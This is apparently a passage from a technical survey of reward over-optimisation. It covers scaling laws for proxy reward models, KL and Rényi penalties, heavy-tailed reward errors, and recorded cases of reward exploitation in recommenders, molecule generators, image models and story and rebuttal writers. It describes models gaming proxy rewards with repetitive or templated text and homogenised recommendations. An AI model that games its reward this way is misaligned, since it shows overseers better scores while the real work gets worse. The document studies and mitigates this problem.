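One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n kept using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

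| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for single prompts are much noisier than the averages. The last row also shows a weakness of the method, because the gold model scored the pothole above the usual solution, the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which can itself depart from human judgement. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They add that the proxy and gold models may share errors, which would make the proxy look better than it is.

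### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model, and let R be the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the curves well:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

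For best-of-n, the slope of R is a − 2b · d. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). As an illustration, a = 1 and b = 0.2 put the peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so 6.25 nats corresponds to an n of about 1,400. With the same a and b, other values of n give these results:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
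|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak. A hundred samples give 94% of the maximum gain, and increasing the number from 1,400 to 60,000 loses only 7% of that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000.

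Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for the divergence gives only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most produce the better one every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula would give 6.24 nats at n = 1,400. It is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. At n = 1,400, every output would need a probability well below one in two million. That is realistic for long answers, but not for a model that names the same city almost every time.

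For reinforcement learning, the slope of R is a − b · log d − b, which reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, or 20 nats, and the gain is 1.79. If b falls to 0.3, the peak moves to 106 nats, so a small error in estimating b could lead a developer to train far too long. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong for very small distances. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without this defect, but these either predicted R less well at larger distances or needed an extra constant.

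Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise, so the same number of nats represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score makes the methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was nearly the same for every proxy size, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. In the formula, a smaller b makes the peak higher and moves it further out.

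More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation when Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising, because a more capable model might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, since it started with better answers. With only two sizes compared, this is weak evidence about today's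 much larger models.

Gao and colleagues ran all these experiments without a KL penalty, because in a separate test the penalty had not improved the results. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, however strong the penalty was. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, so its effect on the gold score was like stopping the training early. They caution that this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

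The penalty can still be useful despite this finding. Ackermann and colleagues explain that a reward model learns from the starting model's outputs, so a penalty keeps the policy close to that model, where the scores are more accurate, although this limits what the policy can learn. Early stopping might also have prevented the collapse they saw when a language model judged the answers, but only if someone had noticed the collapse in time.

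### Noise that looks like quality

Gao and colleagues explain their curves using four kinds of Goodhart error from an earlier classification. Regressional error comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing outputs with high scores then selects for good quality and for lucky errors in proportion to their variances:

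real gain = proxy gain · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error in the proxy reward has the same variance as true quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than the average answer. If the error has three times the variance of true quality, the answer is on average half a point better.

The formula for the best KL-penalised policy gives the same result. It multiplies each output's probability by exp((quality + error)/β), which is exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β). Since quality and error are independent, each shifts on its own. With variances v for quality and w for error, average quality rises by v/β, average error rises by w/β, and the divergence is (v + w)/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

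real gain = d · √2 · v / √(v + w)

This is a straight line in d, like the term a · d in the two laws. With v = 1, the slope is 1.41 without error and 1 if the error also has a variance of 1. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less efficient, but it can't make the gold score fall.

Causal error has a similar effect. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy can learn to reward length. Making an answer longer then raises its score without making it more informative.

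### Outputs the proxy has not seen

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal error, which arises when optimisation moves outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, but a policy can write answers far longer than any in it. If so, the smaller b of larger proxies would mean that they are more reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

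A calculation in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how a useful proxy can turn harmful. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) imagines a model with three possible outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the proxy likes. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks informative on ordinary samples. Applying the formula for the best policy gives:

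| Penalty | Share of the third output | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| β = 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| β = 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| β = 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| β = 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, the policy improves by producing the weaker common output less often. Once that output has nearly gone, the policy can only raise its proxy score by producing the third output more often. Quality falls by more than half over the last 0.02 of proxy score gained.

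*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that stronger optimisation makes an unwanted trait more common if that trait is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring outputs. This holds for both best-of-n and a KL penalty. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β implies that, as 1/β increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and proxy score among the current policy's outputs. Quality therefore peaks when that covariance falls to zero. The covariance can later become negative even if quality and proxy score are strongly correlated among the starting model's outputs.

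The remaining kind, adversarial error, occurs when a policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models could not do this, and warned that their laws might not hold for models that could.

### When a small divergence is no protection

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors get larger.

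Suppose that, for the starting model, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Consider a policy that behaves like the starting model 99% of the time and otherwise produces outputs with errors above 1,000. The average reward rises by more than 10. The starting model produces such outputs only once in a billion samples, so the divergence is

KL ≈ 0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log 0.99 = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats

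If the policy instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs, the average reward still rises by more than 10, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. In general, giving errors above t a total probability of c/t raises the average reward by at least about c, with a divergence of roughly (c/t) · log(c · t²) nats. The divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, because the logarithm grows much more slowly than t. The average reward can therefore become arbitrarily large while the policy remains almost identical to the starting model and no better.

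When errors have light tails, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. For example, if the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs requires 0.01 · (1,000 + log 0.01) − 0.01 = 9.94 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy's average quality grow without limit. Without independence, this can fail even when the tails are light. In one of their examples, quality has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre outputs, those with quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The score is correct on average at every level of quality, yet a score above 6 is roughly a million times as likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error as from an excellent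 one. As selection is restricted to ever higher scores, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to zero.

To test for heavy tails in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, but one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the starting model and gain less than 0.03 in reward. They searched only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so more extreme ones may exist. Kwa and colleagues think the fall that Gao and colleagues measured probably came from errors that depend on quality, not from heavy tails.

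Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence. The version of order 2 is

D₂ = log Σ π(y)² / π₀(y)

Squaring π makes D₂ large when the fine-tuned model produces outputs that the starting model almost never would. In the example with errors above 1,000, the sum is about 0.01² / 10⁻⁹ = 100,000, so D₂ is 11.5 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.151. With errors above 100,000, D₂ rises to 16.1 nats and the KL divergence falls.

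Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model with GRPO and raising the proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of answers but makes the scores heavy-tailed. With a KL penalty, the score from a separate reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off. The penalties differed in a similar way when the policy learned to find meaningless strings that a real reward model scored highly. But they used the same penalty weight (β = 1) throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

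### Training directly on preferences

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Its loss treats β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward, an expression obtained by rearranging the formula for the best policy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. Runs with a weak penalty (low β) often did best a quarter of the way through the first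 pass over the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, barely did.

The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore much stronger than for either formula.

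Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the data constrain the policy. Suppose a question has three possible answers, to which the starting model assigns equal probability. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities and is lowest when they are equal. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% minimise it, but so do 5%, 5% and 90%. The loss therefore does not stop the policy from moving towards an answer that nobody has assessed.

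### How much distance the data can support

If a proxy is only reliable near its data, the right amount of optimisation should depend on how many comparisons people have made. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that treats the two separately:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

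The smaller of two limits applies. The limit with K is the straight line that an error-free normal reward gives, σ · √2 · d. The limit with M comes from counting the answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data give no information about the rest. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than σ · √(2 · log m) above the mean, so even perfect use of the data can't gain much more than that.

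The limit suggests allowing a divergence of about log(pM). If 2pM is 100,000, this is 11.5 nats, and doubling the data would allow only 0.69 nats more. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of ten amounts of data, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and found the highest average gold score that best-of-n could reach. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. Adding data clearly has diminishing returns, but these results barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. With larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't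 show whether the same law holds when training changes the policy itself.

The theory predicts a limit on how far optimising the proxy can improve true quality, but it doesn't predict that quality will eventually fall. The proof takes the proxy score to be the best possible estimate of true quality given the data. Any policy's average quality then equals its average proxy score, so one can't rise while the other falls. Real proxies can be over-optimised because they are overconfident about some outputs. Better calibration on unfamiliar outputs could therefore prevent the fall in quality even without new data, though it couldn't raise the limit.

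Another option is to collect new comparisons during training and update the proxy. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run of length d into k such rounds adds b · d · log k to the final gold score. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.48, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to 4.28. This is probably too optimistic, because each round would cover a distance of only 1.12, and the formula is least reliable near zero.

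### What carries over to diversity

None of these experiments used a diversity reward, so most of what follows is argument rather than measurement.

Some diversity scores, such as GPTRec's genre distance, are calculated exactly rather than estimated by a trained network, so they are as accurate for unusual lists as for ordinary ones. But genre distance can still differ from the variety that viewers notice. Two films with different genre labels may feel much the same to a viewer, and two dramas may have little in common. This mismatch acts like noise in the reward. If only half the variance in the score between lists reflected variety that viewers notice, and the conditions for the noise formula held, only half of any gain in the score would be a gain in that variety.

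Making a learned proxy larger or training it on more comparisons would reduce its errors, but neither can improve an exact formula. Developers have to change the formula, for example by including plot or tone in the distance it measures.

Many diversity scores are also bounded, which rules out the heavy-tailed failure. If a score lies between 0 and B, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy at a given KL divergence can change the score's average by at most B · √(KL/2). At 0.151 nats, a bounded score could gain at most 0.27 · B, whereas the heavy-tailed reward gained more than 10. If true quality is bounded too, the same limit applies to how far it can fall. From 2 nats upward, the limit is at least as large as the score's full range, so it no longer constrains the change.

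Optimising a bounded proxy reward can still greatly reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly, without sampling noise, for a model with five outputs and a proxy that is never wrong by more than 0.9. As the KL penalty weakened, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40. With best-of-n, it peaked at 0.68 and eventually approached 0.10. *Forty Shades of Blue* found a similar problem with a real diversity reward, where the distance between answers was bounded but giving it a large weight still ruined accuracy. It is therefore useful to compare the most that diversity can add to the reward with the most that quality can add.

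The risk of over-optimisation also depends on how easily a policy can reach the maximum of a bounded reward. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes bounded rewards by how densely the starting model's outputs are concentrated near the maximum. If 1% of a recommender's lists already have the highest possible diversity, the policy can learn to produce only such lists with a KL divergence from the starting model of log 100, or 4.6 nats. If one list in a million does, the divergence is 13.8 nats. A limit on divergence therefore gives little protection against bad outputs that are diverse and already fairly common in the starting model.

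Capping the reward has a drawback when large differences in reward reflect real differences in outcome. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program with a capped reward, which would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. This objection seems weaker for diversity, since there is a limit to how varied a list of ten films can be.

Learned diversity scores, such as those from classifiers trained to predict whether two answers mean the same thing, should behave more like the proxies that Gao and colleagues studied. They may even fail sooner, because rewarding answers for being different pushes the policy towards unusual outputs, and the classifier's training data probably contains few of those. This could be tested by training a policy against a small classifier and measuring the diversity of its answers with a much larger one, or with human raters.

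Adding a diversity reward also makes KL divergence a poorer guide to when the quality score will fail. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. For example, a policy that learns to use ten correct methods instead of one may diverge by several nats without exploiting the quality score. A developer who found a safe limit of 20 nats when training for quality alone can't assume that limit is still right once diversity is part of the reward.

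## Recorded cases of models exploiting the reward

The experiments in the previous section had a gold score, which showed when optimising a proxy reward stopped improving the outputs. Developers of real systems rarely have one, so they have usually discovered reward exploitation by measuring something the reward left out or by looking at the outputs.

### A recommender trained on another recommender's scores

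A reward for recommending the right item scores almost every recommendation 0, because the log contains only one item that the person chose next. For finer feedback, developers can use the scores of a conventional recommender, which rates every item in the catalogue for every person. Researchers call these scores collaborative rewards, because the recommender has learned from the combined histories of many people.

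In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li and colleagues first trained a small language model to predict the next product in people's Amazon histories. They also trained SASRec on these histories, froze it, and used its score for each recommendation as the reward in GRPO. In the main version, the language model identifies each product by a Semantic ID, a short sequence of codes based on its title, brand, categories and description. Another version uses Atomic IDs, which represent each product with a single token.

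On beauty products, reinforcement fine-tuning barely changed the hit rate (the share of users whose next product appeared in their list of ten), which went from 0.0851 to 0.0843. But the number of different products ranked first across all 15,750 test users fell from 1,317 to 837. On sports products, that number fell from 840 to 169, and the hit rate fell from 0.0473 to 0.0418. With Atomic IDs, the number of different products ranked first fell by 37% on beauty and 64% on sports.

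Li and colleagues noticed this by counting the products in first place. The hit rate on beauty products alone would not have revealed it. They then checked which users had lost out. Among users whose next product was between the 20th and 80th percentiles of popularity, the hit rate on beauty products fell from 0.0346 to 0.0315. That is only about 20 fewer hits among 6,586 users, but the loss appeared in every run. On sports products, hits in this group fell from about 93 to 41.

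Training with GRPO on random rewards still left 1,313 different products in first place in the beauty catalogue, so GRPO itself did not cause the loss of diversity. When SASRec, which supplied the reward, ranked the same catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different products first, with a hit rate of 0.0695. SASRec therefore distinguished well between users, yet training on its reward made the language model's recommendations more alike.

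### Splitting each score into an average and a remainder

To find the cause, Li and colleagues split SASRec's score for user u and item i into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is the item's average score across many users, and ε(u, i) is how far this user's score differs from that average. For example, suppose there are only two users and three products:

| | Shampoo | Face mask | Nail varnish |
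|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben's score | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Item average | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ana's remainder | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Ben's remainder | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The face mask scores highest for Ana and the nail varnish for Ben. A policy that recommends these gets an average reward of 6, while one that chooses at random averages 4. But recommending shampoo to both averages 5, so a policy can get half of the possible improvement over random choice without using anyone's history.

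The same applies to larger catalogues. If a policy ignores the user's history and recommends item i with probability π(i), its average reward is

Σ π(i) · m(i)

The remainders disappear because each item's remainders average to zero across users. A policy can therefore earn the item averages by recommending the same items to everyone, but it must distinguish between users to gain from the remainders.

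The averages are probably also easier to learn. Shampoo scores fairly well with both users, whereas Ana's score for the face mask raises its probability and Ben's lowers it. Until the model can distinguish the two users, the updates for the face mask mostly cancel. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but they did train on each part of the score separately.

They estimated the averages by having SASRec score the whole catalogue for 4,000 training histories. The table gives results with Semantic IDs.

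| Reward | Beauty, hit rate | Beauty, different first products | Sports, hit rate | Sports, different first products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement fine-tuning) | 0.0851 | 1,317 | 0.0473 | 840 |
| Full score | 0.0843 | 837 | 0.0418 | 169 |
| Item average only | 0.0318 | 32 | 0.0306 | 15 |
| Full score, ten times the KL weight | 0.0843 | 847 | 0.0426 | 192 |
| Full score with a popularity penalty | 0.0852 | 1,377 | 0.0447 | 349 |
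| Remainder only | 0.0813 | 1,830 | 0.0433 | 699 |
| Remainder divided by its spread | 0.0818 | 1,915 | 0.0464 | 1,652 |

Training on the item average alone left only 32 different first products on beauty, while removing the average raised the number to 1,830. The number also fell as the average was given more weight, from 1,349 when the weight was halved to 358 when it was doubled.

The last row also adjusts for how widely each item's remainders vary. If one product's remainders range from −1 to 1 and another's from −4 to 4, with both averaging zero, the second can earn a much larger reward from the users it suits, so training may still favour it too often. Dividing each remainder by the item's standard deviation puts them on a similar scale. This made little difference on beauty but more than doubled the number of different first products on sports.

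### Why the usual safeguards helped less

Increasing the KL weight β tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, changed almost nothing, probably because the penalty was still very weak. GRPO rescales rewards so that typical differences within a group are around 1. Under the formula for the best policy, a difference of that size could still multiply the odds between two products by about e¹⁰⁰ when β = 0.01. A much stronger penalty might have preserved more variety, but it would also have limited what the model could learn about individual users.

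The popularity penalty helped more, but it removes only part of the problem, because popularity accounts for 38% of the variation in SASRec's average product scores on beauty and 67% on sports.

The popularity penalty did better on beauty than it appears judging by the count of different products alone. It gave 1,377 different first products with a hit rate of 0.0852, almost the same as removing half of the item average (1,349 and 0.0850). Li and colleagues tested only two penalty weights, so a heavier one might have closed more of the gap. On sports, dividing the remainder by its spread gave a higher hit rate and far more variety than the penalty.

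### What the correction cost

On beauty products with Semantic IDs, removing the item average from the reward lowered the hit rate from 0.0843 to 0.0813, or about 47 fewer hits among 15,750 users. This drop was statistically significant in all three runs. In the other three settings, the same correction raised the hit rate. With Atomic IDs, it rose from 0.0888 to 0.0904 on beauty and from 0.0496 to 0.0506 on sports.

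The loss probably occurs because some products suit nearly everyone. If Ana and Ben both gave shampoo a score of 7, it would be the best recommendation for each, but its remainders would be zero, so the corrected reward would favour the face mask for Ana. Consistent with this, dividing the remainder by its spread lowered the hit rate on beauty from 0.1556 to 0.1416 among users whose next product was very popular. Users with less popular choices gained. Removing the average raised the middle group's hit rate on beauty from 0.0315 to 0.0392, above the 0.0346 it had before reinforcement fine-tuning.

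Partial corrections offered a better compromise between variety and accuracy. Removing three-quarters of the item average on beauty gave 1,624 different first products with a hit rate of 0.0841, which is about 80% of the gain in variety from full removal with almost none of the loss in accuracy. Correcting only the 79 products with the highest averages gave 1,130 different first products. Phasing the correction in during training gave less variety than applying a similar average amount throughout, so it seems better to correct the reward from the start than to wait for the recommendations to narrow.

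Other recommenders had the same problem as SASRec. Li and colleagues tested four conventional recommender designs in four settings each, and the number of different first products fell in all 16 combinations. Removing the average raised that number again every time.

However, a simpler reward often did as well as the corrected collaborative rewards. On beauty with Semantic IDs, a reward for finding the right product and ranking it well gave a hit rate of 0.0876 and 1,659 different first products. This run used a higher learning rate, so the comparison is uneven. With Atomic IDs the learning rates were equal, and the simpler reward again did better than both corrections on beauty, with a hit rate of 0.0925 and 953 different first products. Correcting a collaborative reward is therefore most useful to developers who have another reason to use one.

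### Scores that rose while accuracy fell

Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about simple rewards when they developed ReRe, a method for training language-model recommenders. In their experiment on industrial products, described in the first section, a reward for similarity in meaning to the right product and a collaborative reward based on SASRec's score both kept rising as recommendation accuracy fell. They saw the same pattern on toys. The table compares the final NDCG@10 on both datasets.

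| Reward | Industrial products | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Right product only | 0.1220 | 0.0733 |
| Right product, with ranked penalties for wrong ones | 0.1256 | 0.0762 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.0394 | 0.0307 |
| SASRec's score | 0.0414 | 0.0197 |
| SASRec making the recommendations itself | 0.0806 | 0.0374 |

A reward for similarity gives credit for near misses. Two drill bits of different sizes may have almost identical descriptions, but only one fits the customer's drill. Tan and colleagues don't report which wrong products the model chose. On industrial products, though, the right product appeared in the top five for 5.7% of users and in the top ten for 5.9%, so the last five places added very few hits. The model may have filled them with close alternatives to a wrong first guess.

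SASRec's own recommendations were about twice as accurate as those of the model trained on its scores, so SASRec's inaccuracy alone can't explain why the collaborative reward failed. The policy may have learned mostly the item averages, as in the previous case, but Tan and colleagues didn't measure how much the recommendations varied across users.

Accuracy fell far more here than in the experiments on beauty products. The models in this comparison appear to have started without supervised training on recommendations, so they had to learn the task from the reward alone. Their learning rate was also more than 30 times as high. Both differences would make a flawed reward more damaging.

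The fix was to reward the right product again and also penalise confident mistakes. The model generates 16 different products for each user and ranks them by probability. The right product earns 1, and the wrong ones share a total penalty of 1 in proportion to 1/log(rank + 1). In a group of four with the right product ranked second, the wrong products ranked first, third and fourth would lose 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22.

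This reward is hard to exploit because a group's total is always 0 if it includes the right product and −1 if it doesn't. Swapping one wrong product for another can't raise the total. When all the products are wrong, the model learns nothing from a reward for correctness alone, but with the penalties it learns to make the most probable mistakes less likely.

### Molecules that score well but make poor drugs

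A docking program scores how tightly it estimates a molecule would bind to a protein, and researchers often use this score as a reward when searching for new drugs. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, Guo and Schwaller (2024) trained a molecule generator called Saturn on this score alone. After 10,000 docking calculations, Saturn's best scores were about as good as those other generators had reached with 400,000.

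The molecules were poor drug candidates. The best-scoring ones were heavy and greasy, with many carbon atoms, similar to the carbon chains that *Sequence Tutor* produced. Greasy molecules tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly in water. Guo and Schwaller noticed the problem by looking at the structures and checking properties that the reward omitted. Other generators trained on docking scores also produced molecules with low drug-likeness, so the fault wasn't specific to Saturn.

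To fix this, they added the missing properties to the reward:

reward = (docking · drug-likeness · ease of synthesis · route)^(1/4)

Each part of the reward lies between 0 and 1. The route score comes from AiZynthFinder, a program that works backwards from a molecule to ingredients that chemists can buy. If any part is 0, the whole reward is 0, so a molecule with no route gets a reward of 0 even if it scores 0.9 on each of the other three parts. A simple average would give it 0.675.

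In the table, "different candidates" is the number of molecules with strong docking scores that are not too similar to one another. The figures for Graph GA and RGFN, two other generators, come from earlier work.

| Generator and reward | Different candidates per run | Molecular weight | Drug-likeness | Share with a route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph GA, docking only | Not reported | 521 | 0.32 | 0% |
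| RGFN, docking only | Not reported | 526 | 0.23 | 65% |
| Saturn, docking and route | 49 | 442 | 0.36 | 84% |
| Saturn, all four properties | 4 | 368 | 0.70 | 91% |

Guo and Schwaller warn that the generators are not directly comparable, because they differ in training data, reward and number of calculations. The two Saturn rows are a fairer comparison. When the reward covered only docking and the route, most of the molecules had a route but their drug-likeness was still low. Adding drug-likeness and ease of synthesis to the reward nearly doubled the drug-likeness score, but reduced the number of different candidates found in each run of 1,000 calculations from 49 to about four.

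A chemist may be unable to make a molecule even when it has a predicted synthesis route, and Saturn was trained on the same program that was later used to evaluate it. Even generators limited to known reactions make mistakes. A supplier was asked to make 70 molecules designed by one of them, SyntheMol, and succeeded with 58.

### How often optimisation produces molecules nobody can make

In an earlier study, *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, Gao and Coley (2020) measured this problem in three generators, using 14 rewards that each combined several molecular properties. One generator was a sequence model, and the other two used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine molecules. Gao and Coley used ASKCOS, another route-finding program, to check the 100 highest-scoring molecules for each reward.

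On the harder goals, ASKCOS found a route for only 30.2% of these molecules, compared with 68.3% of random molecules from ChEMBL, the database the generators started from. When generators only imitated a database, the share of makeable molecules was about the same as in the database itself. So most of the loss came from pursuing the reward rather than from generating new molecules. For several goals, ASKCOS found routes for few or none of the top 100 molecules, so filtering left little to choose from.

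Gao and Coley then multiplied the original reward by a quick estimate of how easy each molecule would be to make. The share with a route rose to 80.2% with an estimate called SA_Score, but only to 55.4% with another called SCScore. The difference reflects how well each estimate agrees with ASKCOS. Given one molecule with a route and one without, SA_Score rates the one with a route as easier to make about 87% of the time, and SCScore does so 61% of the time. Counting the characters in each molecule's written form does better than SCScore, at 69%.

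The correction lowered the best score on the original goal, in some cases by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for some goals it improved the best molecule that could be made. Gao and Coley suggest first optimising without the correction and filtering out molecules that have no synthesis route, then adding the correction only if the remaining molecules are much worse than those removed.

### Image generators

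Image generators can lose quality and variety together in much the same way. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps. One reward measured whether text in the image was readable. Without a KL penalty, accuracy on this task rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. The researchers saw this both in the images and in scores they hadn't used for training.

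Another reward, GenEval, checks whether an image shows the requested objects in the right colours and positions. The HPSv3 scores in the table are a separate model's predictions of how much people would like the images.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
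| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

(The third row also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which He and colleagues found slightly helpful on its own.)

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose rewards look most suspicious. It compares each image's rank on the training reward with its average rank on two other reward models. An image that ranks above 95% of the batch on readable text but above only 40% and 30% on the other two scores has a gap of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, which makes it a strong candidate for the penalty. GARDO also updates the reference model during training and gives good images more weight if they differ from the rest of their group. Without this extra weighting, diversity on GenEval was 19.98 instead of 24.95.

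GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty while preserving image quality much better. The ordinary KL penalty gave a higher HPSv3 score than GARDO, but the model learned the task more slowly. Two of the paper's test scores come from the reward models that help choose which images to penalise, so HPSv3 is better evidence than those scores that the method works.

### Text that exploits quality and diversity scores

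Language models can also earn good quality scores with repetitive text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that learned to write stories from ratings it produced itself. A measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, which the paper attributes to judges that overlook repetition. Some stories also contained stray symbols or text from other languages. In one, a reporter had covered small-town oddities for "__+#", presumably in place of a number of years. The paper's method, which compares stories in pairs and follows a planned training order, lowered the repetition measure to 7.52, below its level before training.

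A diversity reward can help reduce reward exploitation. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) trained a model to answer criticism from academic reviewers, with rewards for format and content. The model learned to give templated replies that scored well but were easy for people to recognise as artificial. The researchers then added a reward for replies that differed in meaning from a fixed set of generic ones. The paper gives sample replies to show that the new ones were more varied. But the added reward doesn't compare the model's replies with one another, so a new template could earn the full bonus every time if it differed enough from the generic examples.

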